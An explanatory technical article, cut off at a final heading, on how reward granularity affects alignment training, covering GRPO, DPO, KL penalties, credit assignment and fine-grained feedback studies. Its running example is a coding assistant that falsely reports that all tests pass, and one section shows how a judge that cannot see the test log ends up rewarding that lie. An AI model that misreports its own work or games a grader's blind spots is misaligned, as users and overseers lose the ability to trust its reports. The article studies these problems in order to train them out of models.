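# Token, segment, response and trajectory rewards in alignment training

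## How a training signal reaches individual tokens

Alignment training adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text so that its answers are more helpful, honest and harmless. Much of this training uses scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In other set-ups, a program scores the answers, for instance by running a test suite on code the model has written.

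Developers can attach a reward or penalty to a single word or to several hours of an agent's work. The size of that unit is the signal's granularity. Granularity matters because people usually judge whole answers, while training updates a model's weights through the probabilities of individual tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text.

### One token at a time

At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the prefix (the part of the response already written). It draws one token, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, as in the notation of *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

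π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and π the model, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls the policy. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so appending the token gives the next state. A score on text of any length can change the model's behaviour only by raising some next-token probabilities and lowering others.

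This section uses one example throughout. A user asks a coding assistant to fix a date parser and report the result. The assistant answers in four sentences, saying that it found the bug, that it corrected the leap-year check, that all tests pass, and that the public interface is unchanged. Only the third sentence is false, because two tests fail.

In this answer, the word "pass" is a token, or close to one. The third sentence is a segment, a passage within a response such as a sentence, a reasoning step or a marked span. All four sentences make up the response, and a single score for them is a response-level reward. If the assistant works as an agent, running commands and reading their output before it reports, then each message or tool call up to the next observation is a turn, and the full sequence of turns and observations is a trajectory. An outcome reward is computed only from the final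 result, while a process reward is given for the intermediate steps.

Tokens, segments, responses and trajectories nest inside one another and vary widely in size. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts an easy school-maths solution at about 500 tokens and the average DeepSeek-R1 answer to a hard competition problem at about 23,000. Agents in one software-engineering set-up averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, so a single pass-or-fail mark at the end of such a run covers a great many tokens.

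### The policy gradient and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning converts scores into weight changes through the policy gradient. The model writes an answer, the trainer works out how much better or worse than expected it did, and the weights shift so that the tokens in a better answer become more likely and the tokens in a worse one less likely. As a formula:

change in weights ∝ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

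The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and the state sₜ is the prompt plus the answer tokens before position t. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) as the direction in which to move the weights to make token yₜ more probable at that point, and the advantage Aₜ as the number that determines whether to move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. Granularity affects the update only through Aₜ, which can be the same for all tokens of an answer or different for each.

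The same advantage affects some tokens more than others. The gradient on a sampled token's raw score (its logit) is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so at equal advantage, a token sampled with probability 0.5 receives a gradient fifty times as large as one sampled with probability 0.99. The scores of tokens the model was almost certain to write therefore barely change, whether the advantage is positive or negative.

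Left alone, a model will follow the reward wherever it leads, including into text that the reward model rates highly by mistake. The usual restraint is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, π₀, and maximises

expected score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was built from, and without restraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over answers the current model writes. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, it splits token by token. A token whose probability training has doubled adds log 2, about 0.69, before multiplication by β.

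Algorithms differ in where they apply this penalty. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, subtracts each token's share of the penalty from that token's own reward. As Lambert describes, a simpler relative called RLOO subtracts the sum of these shares from the answer's single score, while the group-relative method described below usually keeps a separate per-token term in the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a sequence-level penalty penalises each token for the divergence of every token after it, while a token-level penalty penalises it only for its own. Two training runs with the same β can therefore restrain an answer's first words quite differently. Some runs omit the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent examples, and Lambert reports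 that many recipes for training reasoning models also omit it.

### Group-relative training

To compute an advantage, the trainer needs an expectation to compare the score with. PPO trains another network, typically about as large as the language model, to predict the final score from each prefix. This gives every token its own advantage, but the extra network is expensive, and because the reward model usually scores only the last token, accurate predictions in the middle of an answer are hard to learn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) made those two complaints and proposed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the extra network. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt (64 in the DeepSeekMath runs) and compares them with each other:

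advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

Every token of the answer then receives that number.

Suppose the coding assistant's trainer samples four answers, and a grader who has seen the test log gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The answer with the false sentence scored 0, so all four of its sentences get an advantage of −1. This makes "All tests pass" less likely, along with the accurate sentences about the bug, the fix and the interface.

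*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes this as treating the full response as a single action, as the reinforcement-learning literature does for a one-shot bet. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe the reverse problem in *ProbePO*, where a wrong turn in a successful answer gets as much reinforcement as the later step that repairs it.

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all answers agree. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the one successful answer gets an advantage of about +1.7, compared with +1 in the running example. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division, which would change the advantages in the running example to +0.5 and −0.5. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero under either rule and the model learns nothing from the prompt, which is a problem when all four answers lie.

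The original GRPO loss also averages over each answer's length. In Lambert's worked example, with identical advantages, each token of a four-token answer gets a gradient of 0.25 and each token of a seven-token answer gets 0.14. A false claim in a long report therefore gets a smaller gradient per token than the same claim in a short one, even when both answers have an advantage of −1.

### Direct preference optimisation

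Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without both the reward model and the sampling loop. It takes a fixed dataset in which each prompt x comes with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and minimises

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each bracket measures how much more probable training has made an answer than it was under the frozen reference model. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2. It falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. The gradient raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with a larger weight when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. The KL penalty has not vanished: *Direct Preference Optimization* derives the loss from the same penalised objective, and β plays the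 same part.

DPO compares whole answers, but the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the loss can also be read token by token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show that β log(π/π₀) at a single position acts as an implicit reward for that token. They argue that this lets DPO do some credit assignment, which means working out which parts of an output caused its score. In *T-REG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) accept the derivation but object that nothing in the data directly guides how the reward is spread over the tokens.

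How well the signal spreads across tokens depends heavily on the preference pair. If the honest and false reports share the same first two sentences, the terms for those sentences are identical in both ratios and cancel. The loss then acts only from the first word that differs, here at the start of the third sentence. If the reports have nothing in common, the loss lowers the probability of every token in the false one, including those in true statements. Building preference pairs through minimal edits therefore makes the signal more fine-grained, even if that isn't the intent.

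### What a token deserves

To judge whether an advantage falls in the right place, one needs a definition of the right place. Let Vₜ be the expected final score once the first t tokens are on the page, if the current model goes on to finish the answer. Hu and colleagues define the credit of token t as the change in that expectation when the token is written:

creditₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

The credits add up to the final score minus V₀, the score expected from the prompt alone. GRPO estimates V₀ with its group mean, but it doesn't estimate the expected score at any of the steps in between.

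Suppose the expected score is 0.5 at the outset, still 0.5 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second, and 0 after the third, because the grader gives a score of 0 to any report with a false test result. The four sentences then get credits of 0, +0.1, −0.6 and 0, which sum to −0.5, whereas GRPO gave each sentence −1.

Weighting every token by the whole answer's score gives, on average, the same policy gradient as weighting each token by its own credit, apart from distortions caused by GRPO's normalisation. True sentences that are penalised in dishonest reports also appear in honest ones, where they receive +1, and the updates cancel. But the gradient is noisier, because each batch includes rewards and penalties for a good deal of text that made no difference. How much this noise harms real training is an empirical question.

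Under this definition, credit goes to the token where the outcome becomes settled, which may not be the token that makes the statement false. If the model nearly always continues "All tests" with "pass", most of the drop in expected score occurs at "All", and almost none occurs at "pass", the word that makes the sentence false. If the model produces the lie every time, its expected score is zero from the start, so no token in the lie can lower it. And if the model often corrects itself in the fourth sentence, the lie in the third lowers the expected score less. Credit therefore measures a token's influence on the score given the model's current behavior, which is different from the blame a reader of the report would assign.

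Zhang warns that what would have happened otherwise depends on which alternative token is considered, what finishes the text and what grades it, and that different answers define different quantities. The direct way to measure credit is to hold a prefix fixed, let the model finish it several times and average the scores. For scores between 0 and 1, Hu and colleagues show that the standard error of this average is at most 0.5/√M for M continuations. Getting the standard error for one prefix down to 0.1 can therefore take 25 complete continuations, which is why trainers look for substitutes that need less computation.

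### Three separate choices

Descriptions such as "token-level training" conflate three choices that a developer can make independently: what the grader scores, which tokens the score applies to and with what weight, and which prefixes the model trains from. *DeepSeekMath* compares training methods using a similar division into a reward function, a coefficient on each token's gradient and a source of data. The table shows the three choices for the methods above and for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

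| Method | What the grader scores | Tokens the score reaches | Prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nothing; the examples count as good | Every token, with equal weight | Those in the example answers |
| DPO | Which of two responses is better | Every token of both, up in one and down in the other | Those in a fixed dataset |
| PPO with a response-level reward | The response | Every token, each with its own estimated advantage | The model's own |
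| GRPO with an outcome reward | The response | Every token, all with the same advantage | The model's own |
| GRPO with a process reward | Each reasoning step | The tokens of that step and of all earlier steps | The model's own |

The last row shows that a score given to one step can also affect tokens outside that step. *DeepSeekMath*'s process-reward version of GRPO sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and every later one. If the third sentence of the coding report carried −1 and the others 0, the penalty would apply to the first three sentences but not the fourth. The update would make the first two sentences less likely even though they are true and the grader correctly identified the third as the lie. The rationale is that earlier text may have led to the later error.

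For agents, *How Much, Then Where* (2026) separates how much credit an action deserves from how that credit is spread over the action's tokens. It points out that careless averaging undoes the choice of how much credit each action gets. When the loss averages over all tokens in a batch, two tool calls with identical credit have different total effects if one is longer.

The choice of prefixes receives the least attention, partly because the training algorithm tends to settle it by default. Sun gives the classical argument for training on text the model has written itself. A model trained only on other writers' prefixes will eventually make a mistake, then have to continue a kind of text it never trained on, and make more mistakes. In the worst case, its expected number of errors grows with the square of the answer's length. If the model instead gets correct guidance on prefixes it wrote itself,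 the bound grows only in proportion to length. *DeepSeekMath* reports a small experiment consistent with this, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model and two maths benchmarks. Fine-tuning on correct answers drawn from the current model did about as well at first as fine-tuning on correct answers drawn from its starting version, and clearly better later.

That evidence comes from mathematics, and safety adds another difficulty. A model's own samples cover the openings it tends to write, but not those that someone else can force on it by writing the first words of a harmful answer and having the model continue. A developer can add such openings to training. In the running example, the trainer could begin each attempt just after "All tests pass" and reward the model for taking the claim back in the next sentence. The grader would still score a whole response, and all the tokens the model added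 would still share one advantage, but the new prefix would let the model practise retracting the claim.

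## Scoring the whole response

Most alignment training gives each response a single score. People can often say which of two answers they prefer but not which words made the difference, and a test suite gives one result for a whole program. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) argues that when human preferences are noisy and concern only the whole response, splitting the score over tokens can amplify the noise and destabilise training.

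The best argument for a single score is mathematical. Spreading the same score over the tokens doesn't change which policy is best.

### Splitting a score leaves the best policy unchanged

Suppose a trainer replaces a response's score R with rewards r₁, r₂, … on its tokens, and that these rewards add up to R for every complete response. The proof takes two lines:

1. The token rewards and the score have the same total on every response, so they have the same average over the responses that any given policy writes.
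2. Two objectives that agree on every policy have the same maximum, so the same policy is best under both.

A KL penalty makes no difference, because both objectives subtract the same amount. *RUDDER* (2018), which introduced a method for tasks with delayed rewards, proves the result for sequential decision problems in general.

An older version of the idea is potential-based reward shaping. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, which for a language model means every prefix. The trainer then adds to each token's reward the change in potential that the token brings about:

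r′ₜ = rₜ + Φ(prefix after token t) − Φ(prefix before token t)

Summing these differences in potential over a response cancels the intermediate potentials, leaving the last minus the first. The first depends only on the prompt, so if the last is zero for every finished response, shaping shifts the totals of all responses to a prompt by the same amount and preserves their ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping of this form preserves the best policy, and that any other kind of addition may change it unless one assumes more about the problem. For text, shaping that keeps each response's total the same is nearly equivalent to potential-based shaping, because each prefix has only one history, and the net reward the trainer has moved onto it so far can therefore serve as its potential.

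The credits in the coding example are potential-based rewards, with the expected score as the potential. They total −0.5 for the false report and +0.5 for a report that scores 1, so the two still differ by one point.

However, redistribution can change how quickly training reaches the best policy. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divided each response's score among its tokens according to the reward model's attention to each one. They showed that the best policy stayed the same and reported faster, more stable training. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives some intuition for this. For several classical algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but starts with different estimates of how good each action is.

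The guarantee fails once the totals differ. Suppose the coding assistant's trainer adds 0.1 for every sentence that describes a check. A dishonest report with ten such sentences then earns as much reward as a short honest one. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer runs or delayed endings, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which run scores higher.

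### The token rewards inside DPO

DPO's implicit token reward, β log(π/π₀), fits the same pattern. Rafailov and colleagues show what it equals once training has reached the best policy π*:

β log [π*(yₜ | sₜ) / π₀(yₜ | sₜ)] = rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)

Here V* is the remaining reward from a given prefix under the best policy, minus the KL penalty. The right-hand side is the shaping formula with V* as the potential. So in principle, comparing whole answers to the same prompt is enough to learn the best policy for any token-level reward. How close DPO comes to the intended reward depends on the preference data.

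Rafailov and colleagues looked for this credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone who had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job asked whether to negotiate. The researchers altered a correct summary so that the offer became $250,000 and the job a management position. The model's token rewards changed mainly at the two errors, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. This is a qualitative illustration, and the errors were glaring. Zhou and colleagues improved on DPO's own credit assignment by adding explicit guidance on token rewards, which raised win rates over plain DPO by up to 3.8 points on one instruction-following benchmark and 4.4 on another.

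### How shared text cancels out

Under GRPO, any credit assignment has to come from comparing answers. Suppose all four reports in the running example open with the same true sentence about the bug. Its advantages add up to

+1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0

and, if the loss weights all tokens equally, the update leaves that sentence alone. Now suppose both low-scoring reports claim that all tests pass, while both high-scoring ones admit that two fail. The false claim collects −2 and the admission +2. Nobody has told the trainer which sentence was the lie, but the update falls mainly on the sentences that differ.

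All four reports contain the fourth sentence, about the unchanged interface, but it follows an admission in two of them and a lie in the other two. The model is therefore trained on the same words in two different contexts, and the updates cancel only to the extent that it represents those contexts similarly.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, looked for this effect in real training runs. "Critic-free" methods, such as GRPO, don't use a second network to predict scores. The researchers measured every token's log-probability before and after single GRPO updates on maths problems. Nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, with many in correct answers becoming less likely and many in wrong answers becoming more likely. This pattern largely disappeared when they trained on correct answers alone, so it must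 come from interaction between correct and wrong answers.

They explain the interaction with an approximation for small updates:

change in log-probability of token j ≈ (η/N) × Σₖ Aₖ ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩

Here η is the learning rate, N is the number of tokens in the batch, and gⱼ is the weight change that would make token j more likely. The inner product ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ is large when the same weight change would make both tokens more likely. The change in each token's probability therefore depends on the advantages of all the other tokens as well as its own. In the model's last layer, the effect is strong mainly between two occurrences of the same token, where it scales with (1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ), and pⱼ and pₖ are the probabilities the model gave those occurrences. Two occurrences at probability 0.5 interact 2,500 times as strongly as two at 0.99, if their contexts are equally similar. Cheng and colleagues checked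 this by leaving such other occurrences out of the update. These had been raising the target token's probability in about 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for randomly chosen tokens.

To test whether this interaction makes the credit accurate, the researchers let the model finish answers from just before and just after a sampled token and compared success rates. On average, tokens that GRPO had made more likely contributed more to success than tokens it had made less likely, whether they came from correct or incorrect answers. The difference was only thousandths of a point, where success counts as 1, so the credit is right on average but weak for any one token. Training on correct answers alone mostly reinforced formatting and stock phrases, whereas full GRPO gave more weight to words that carry the reasoning.

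It also depends on how the trainer arranges the data. Many training programs randomly split a large batch into smaller ones, which can separate the good and bad answers to a prompt. Cheng and colleagues kept each prompt's answers together and made sure every update contained enough successes and failures. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over six maths benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 45.0%, though some of that gain came from the ordinary run having collapsed during training. On the more stable Qwen3-4B-Base, the average rose from 49.1% to 50.8%. Every response still had a single score. These experiments all used maths problems with right-or-wrong marking, so it remains untested whether cancellation isolates a false sentence in a prose report as well as it isolates a bad algebra step.

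### How much data a single score needs

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare outcome and process supervision in theory. Imagine two learners with the same fixed collection of recorded runs. One sees a reward for every step, the other only each run's total. Jia and colleagues have the second learner fit a step-by-step reward function whose sums match the observed totals, and then train as if those step rewards were real. For runs of H steps, the resulting error in judging a policy is at most of the order of

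H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|ℛ|/δ) / n)

where n is the number of runs, |ℛ| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. For each combination of a state and an action, one compares how often the policy being judged produces it with how often the policy that collected the data did, and C is the largest such ratio.

The coverage assumption is that C is bounded, so the data must already contain, at a reasonable rate, everything the new policy might do. In the worst case, learning from step rewards also requires data in proportion to C. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors polynomial in H. Those factors can still be large. Holding this bound constant requires n to grow with H³, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many runs.

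Coverage is a demanding assumption for language models. In a maze, many routes pass through the same square, so a learner can combine data from them. In text, the state is everything written so far, so two answers that differ in their first word never share a state afterward. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in their discussion of DPO, that the coverage coefficient then essentially becomes a coefficient for whole trajectories, which can grow exponentially with length. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a particular branch at each of 20 forks, the ratio for that path is 2²⁰, or about a million. The theorem therefore undercuts the claim that step labels are necessary in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that learning from whole-response scores takes little data when answers are long.

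It also assumes that each total is the sum of the true step rewards. A lie that doesn't lower the total violates that assumption, and more data won't help.

### Noise from small groups

Cancellation works on average, but it can be incomplete in the small groups that trainers use. Suppose half the answers in a group score 1, and a harmless phrase appears in half of all the answers, regardless of score. In a group of four, there is a one-in-three chance that both appearances are in high-scoring answers or both are in low-scoring ones. The phrase then gets the full +1 or −1 each time, even though it didn't affect the score. For a group of size G, the typical leftover advantage per appearance is 1/√(G − 1), which is 0.58 for four answers and 0.13 for 64.

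Cheng and colleagues saw the corresponding effect in training. The value gap between tokens GRPO promoted and those it suppressed widened as they raised the batch size from 16 to 96 and the number of answers per prompt from one to eight. When almost all answers in a group succeeded or almost all failed, the gap shrank and sometimes reversed.

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, used a simulation with known action values to measure how much scoring the whole response hurts learning. Each run was a series of independent steps, each with 100,000 possible actions, only a few of them good. One learner gave every step the advantage of the whole run, as GRPO does, and the other used each step's own reward. The learner with step rewards did better in every setting, and its lead grew with longer runs, rarer good actions and smaller groups. Because those rewards were perfectly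 accurate, the simulation shows what finer scoring could gain under ideal conditions.

### Errors inside successful answers

Lou and colleagues use the term "positive-credit contamination" for the reinforcement of errors inside successful answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in rewarded answers over the first 50 updates. At each checkpoint, between 1,942 and 3,119 rewarded tokens were inside marked errors.

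In one training example, a model solved a geometry problem correctly after producing broken formulas, stray Korean words and an irrelevant apology-like phrase. Every token received an advantage of 2.65, which is the value for the only correct answer in a group of eight when answers are marked right or wrong. The group therefore had no correct answer without the junk for comparison, and failed answers could offset the credit given to the junk only if they contained it too.

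To test whether such tokens do harm, Lou and colleagues reduced the positive advantage of any token that was much less likely than expected from the model's own predictions. Their method, TACO, affected only about 1.9% of rewarded tokens on average. Across eight maths and science benchmarks, it raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average from 28.6% to 31.8%, and three other models gained between 2.2 and 3.2 points. Reducing the advantage of randomly chosen tokens at the same rate gave only 27.0%, so the choice of tokens mattered. When they doubled the length of training, ordinary GRPO's accuracy on a competition benchmark levelled off and then fell, while TACO's kept rising.

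TACO looks for rare tokens, so it is better suited to detecting garbled text than dishonesty. "All tests pass" is a common phrase in coding reports, and a model may write it with high confidence whether or not it is true.

### When the judge misses the lie

Suppose the grader of the coding reports can no longer see the test log and gives 1 to the two reports that sound finished and 0 to the two that admit failures. The advantages reverse, so the false claim "All tests pass" now gets +2 and the admission gets −2. The shared opening sentence still cancels to 0.

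A grader may instead ignore the test claim and judge only the code. If lying is unrelated to code quality, the false claim gets +1 about as often as −1, so on average training neither reinforces nor discourages it. If the model lies more often in answers that are good in other ways, training reinforces the lie too. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) shows formally that a learner with outcome supervision can tell whether a step was valid only if valid and invalid steps lead to different distributions of outcomes.

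The invariance result applies here too. If the judge's total rewards the lie, every way of splitting that total over the tokens has the same best policy, which is to lie. Fixing this requires new information, such as the test log or a separate verdict on the third sentence.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) provides indirect evidence that a better judge helps even when it scores only the whole response. The experiment trained reward models on the same maths solutions with three kinds of labels: step-by-step verdicts from a large model trained to judge steps, a single verdict per solution from the same model, and a check of the final answer. Each reward model was then tested on picking the best of 500 solutions. Step labels worked best at every amount of training data. But the large model's single verdicts worked noticeably better than final-answer checks, which pass solutions that reach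 the right answer by faulty reasoning. Both methods gave one label per solution, so the improvement came from the judge. According to the paper, the dataset probably exaggerates this weakness of final-answer checks.

### When DPO moves both answers together

DPO has a problem of its own, because its loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. The margin can grow while both become less likely, or while both become more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the cause gradient entanglement. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. After one small DPO update,

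change in log π(y⁺) ∝ ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

change in log π(y⁻) ∝ ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²

Suppose ‖g⁺‖² is 4, ‖g⁻‖² is 9 and the inner product is 5. The preferred answer's log-probability then falls by 1 unit and the rejected answer's falls by 4. The margin grows by 3, which lowers the loss, but the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the two norms are swapped, the log-probabilities rise by 4 and 1 instead, so the rejected answer becomes more likely. If that answer contains instructions for causing harm, training makes the harmful text more likely even as the loss improves.

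The inner product tends to be large when the answers share a lot of text. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The correct answer became more likely when the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when both continued with the word "sentiment". Adding "based on my judgement" to both lowered its probability further.

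In their analysis of a simplified model, DPO hardly changes the probability of the shared text before the difference, makes the correct word at the difference more likely, and makes the shared text after it less likely in the preferred answer. This complicates the case for preference pairs that differ by only a small edit. For example, if an honest and a false coding report differ only in the third sentence, DPO can make the true fourth sentence they share less likely to follow the honest third one. Ending both reports after the third sentence would avoid this.

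In experiments with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries, DPO tended to lower the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers. Variants that explicitly reward the preferred answer's probability raised it, but the equations show that the added reward also makes it harder for the rejected answer's probability to fall. These variants may therefore suit a developer teaching maths from model solutions better than one trying to suppress dangerous answers.

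A falling probability for preferred answers isn't always a fault, however. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred answers before running DPO. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average implicit reward on text from the reference model π₀ equals −β × KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is negative once the policy π differs from the reference model. If the reference model has learned to write like the preferred answers, their probability must on average fall. In their runs without this fine-tuning, the decline largely disappeared. The lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset, which may be better or worse than the ones people compared.

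### When one score is enough

A single score is a reasonable choice when the judge reliably marks down the fault that training is meant to remove, and only some of the model's answers to the same prompt have that fault. It works best when the answers are short, many are sampled for each prompt, and all the answers to a prompt are used in the same update.

Rare faults often fail the second condition. If the coding assistant misreports its tests in 1% of reports, only about 8% of groups of eight reports contain a false one, compared with about 47% of groups of 64. A developer can improve the contrast without changing the granularity, such as by choosing tasks on which the tests are likely to fail.

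The most useful check during training is to have someone with better information than the judge, such as the test log, audit high-scoring answers. If false claims are as common in these as in low-scoring answers, the judge is missing them, and dividing its score among smaller parts of the answer won't help. If the judge catches false claims but they persist, or if the answers also start to lose accurate sentences, poor credit assignment is a more likely cause, and scores for sentences or passages become worth adding. A growing share of groups with identical scores means that fewer prompts contribute to training. Accuracy that levels off and then declines in a long run is a less specific warning, since contamination, unbalanced batches and other instabilities can all cause it.

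Developers using DPO should plot the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers separately, because the margin between them doesn't show whether each is rising or falling. They have a clear reason to stop training if rejected harmful answers become more likely. If preferred answers become less likely, developers should sample from the model to see what it now writes instead.

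## Scoring sentences, segments and tokens

If a judge catches false claims but training fails to remove them, a developer can score units smaller than the whole response. This can change both what the judge scores and which tokens each score applies to. Many published comparisons change both at once, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

Most of the results below measure task performance, such as solved maths problems, correct database queries or answers that another model prefers. Only one experiment measures safety, by measuring the toxicity of generated text. Another counts factual errors, which comes closer to measuring honesty, but a model can get a fact wrong without misreporting anything it has evidence about.

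### People mark the faulty passages

The most informative labels come from people who mark where an answer goes wrong. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Fine-Grained RLHF, a method built around such labels. In the main task, a model answered questions from supplied passages of text. Annotators highlighted irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and any facts that the passages didn't support, and they noted missing information.

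The annotators rarely agreed on exactly where a faulty span began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a clause was irrelevant or a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore scored relevance by the clause, factual accuracy by the sentence and completeness by the whole answer, with a separate reward model for each. The relevance and accuracy models gave each clause or sentence +1 if it was clean and −1 if it was faulty. PPO maximised a weighted sum of the rewards, with a weight of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.3 on each of the others.

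For comparison, the same annotators also gave ordinary preferences between whole answers, which took about as long, roughly six minutes per question. As measured by the accuracy model, 74.9% of sentences were free of factual errors before reinforcement learning, 78.1% after ordinary RLHF and 81.6% after Fine-Grained RLHF. Human evaluators also found fewer factual errors with the fine-grained method. Ordinary RLHF, unlike Fine-Grained RLHF, made the answers less relevant than before. Overall, evaluators modestly favored the fine-grained model, preferring its answer in 30.5% of cases and the ordinary RLHF model's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties.

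Part of the benefit may come from asking clearer questions. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the model trained on overall preferences matched people's choices 57.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The experiment changed the labels, the number of judges and the size of the scored unit together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

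The toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues isolates the placement of the reward better. GPT-2 large continued prompts known to elicit toxic text, and an existing classifier, Perspective, rated the results from 0 to 1. One run received a single reward at the end, equal to one minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after every sentence:

reward for sentence j = toxicity of the first j − 1 sentences − toxicity of the first j sentences

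These differences add up to a constant minus the final toxicity, so both runs favour the same texts, but the sentence-level run learned faster and ended with less toxic text. The toxicity of the most toxic of four continuations per prompt, averaged over prompts, was 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The sentence-level run also produced more fluent text. The continuations had at most 48 tokens. Perspective provided both the reward and the test scores, so some of the gain may reflect weaknesses in the classifier.

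### Learning segment scores from whole-response preferences

Many preference datasets record only which of two answers people liked better. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a segment-level reward model on such data without new labels.

They first had to decide where one segment ends and the next begins. Their rule uses entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token:

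entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. When entropy exceeds a cutoff, set at 1.75 in the main experiments, the next token starts a new segment. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.75 is about that of an even choice among six tokens. The idea is that once a phrase has begun, the rest is easy to predict. In the earlier coding report, "All" might start a segment, and "tests pass" would continue it.

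The reward model gives every segment a score, and the average of these scores is the score of the answer. Training adjusts the segment scores until the preferred answer tends to have the higher average:

probability that y⁺ is preferred = σ(average segment score of y⁺ − average segment score of y⁻)

No label identifies the segment that made an answer better. The model has to learn this from patterns across about 700,000 comparisons, much as GRPO assigns credit using differences between answers.

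During PPO training, the researchers adjusted each segment's score using the mean and standard deviation typical of its position in an answer, then divided the result evenly among the segment's tokens. The table shows their results for Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Both win rates measure general helpfulness, as judged by a language model. The AlpacaEval figure is corrected for answer length.

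| Unit scored | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Mean answer length on AlpacaEval, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 18.89% | 25.1% | 1,473 |
| Response | 27.05% | 31.3% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.56% | 32.8% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.05% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.82% | 27.2% | 1,940 |

Segments, which are longer than a token and shorter than a sentence, gave the best results. The "sentence" condition also split text at commas and colons, so its units were really clauses. On Llama 3 8B, segments again came first, but their lead over tokens on AlpacaEval was only 1.3 points.

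Implementation details mattered as much as the choice of unit. Without the correction for position, the segment method's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 31.05% to 19.64%, well below the response-level result. This is probably because the reward model learned from average segment scores, while PPO maximises their sum. If typical segments have positive scores, a longer answer of the same average quality earns more. The correction removes much of this incentive by subtracting the typical score for each position, and answers were longer without the correction.

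Yin and colleagues also tried using an ordinary response-level reward model to score segments. The win rate dropped to 14.39%, lower than before training. A reward model that scores finished answers accurately therefore can't be assumed to score segments well.

### Redistributing a response's score

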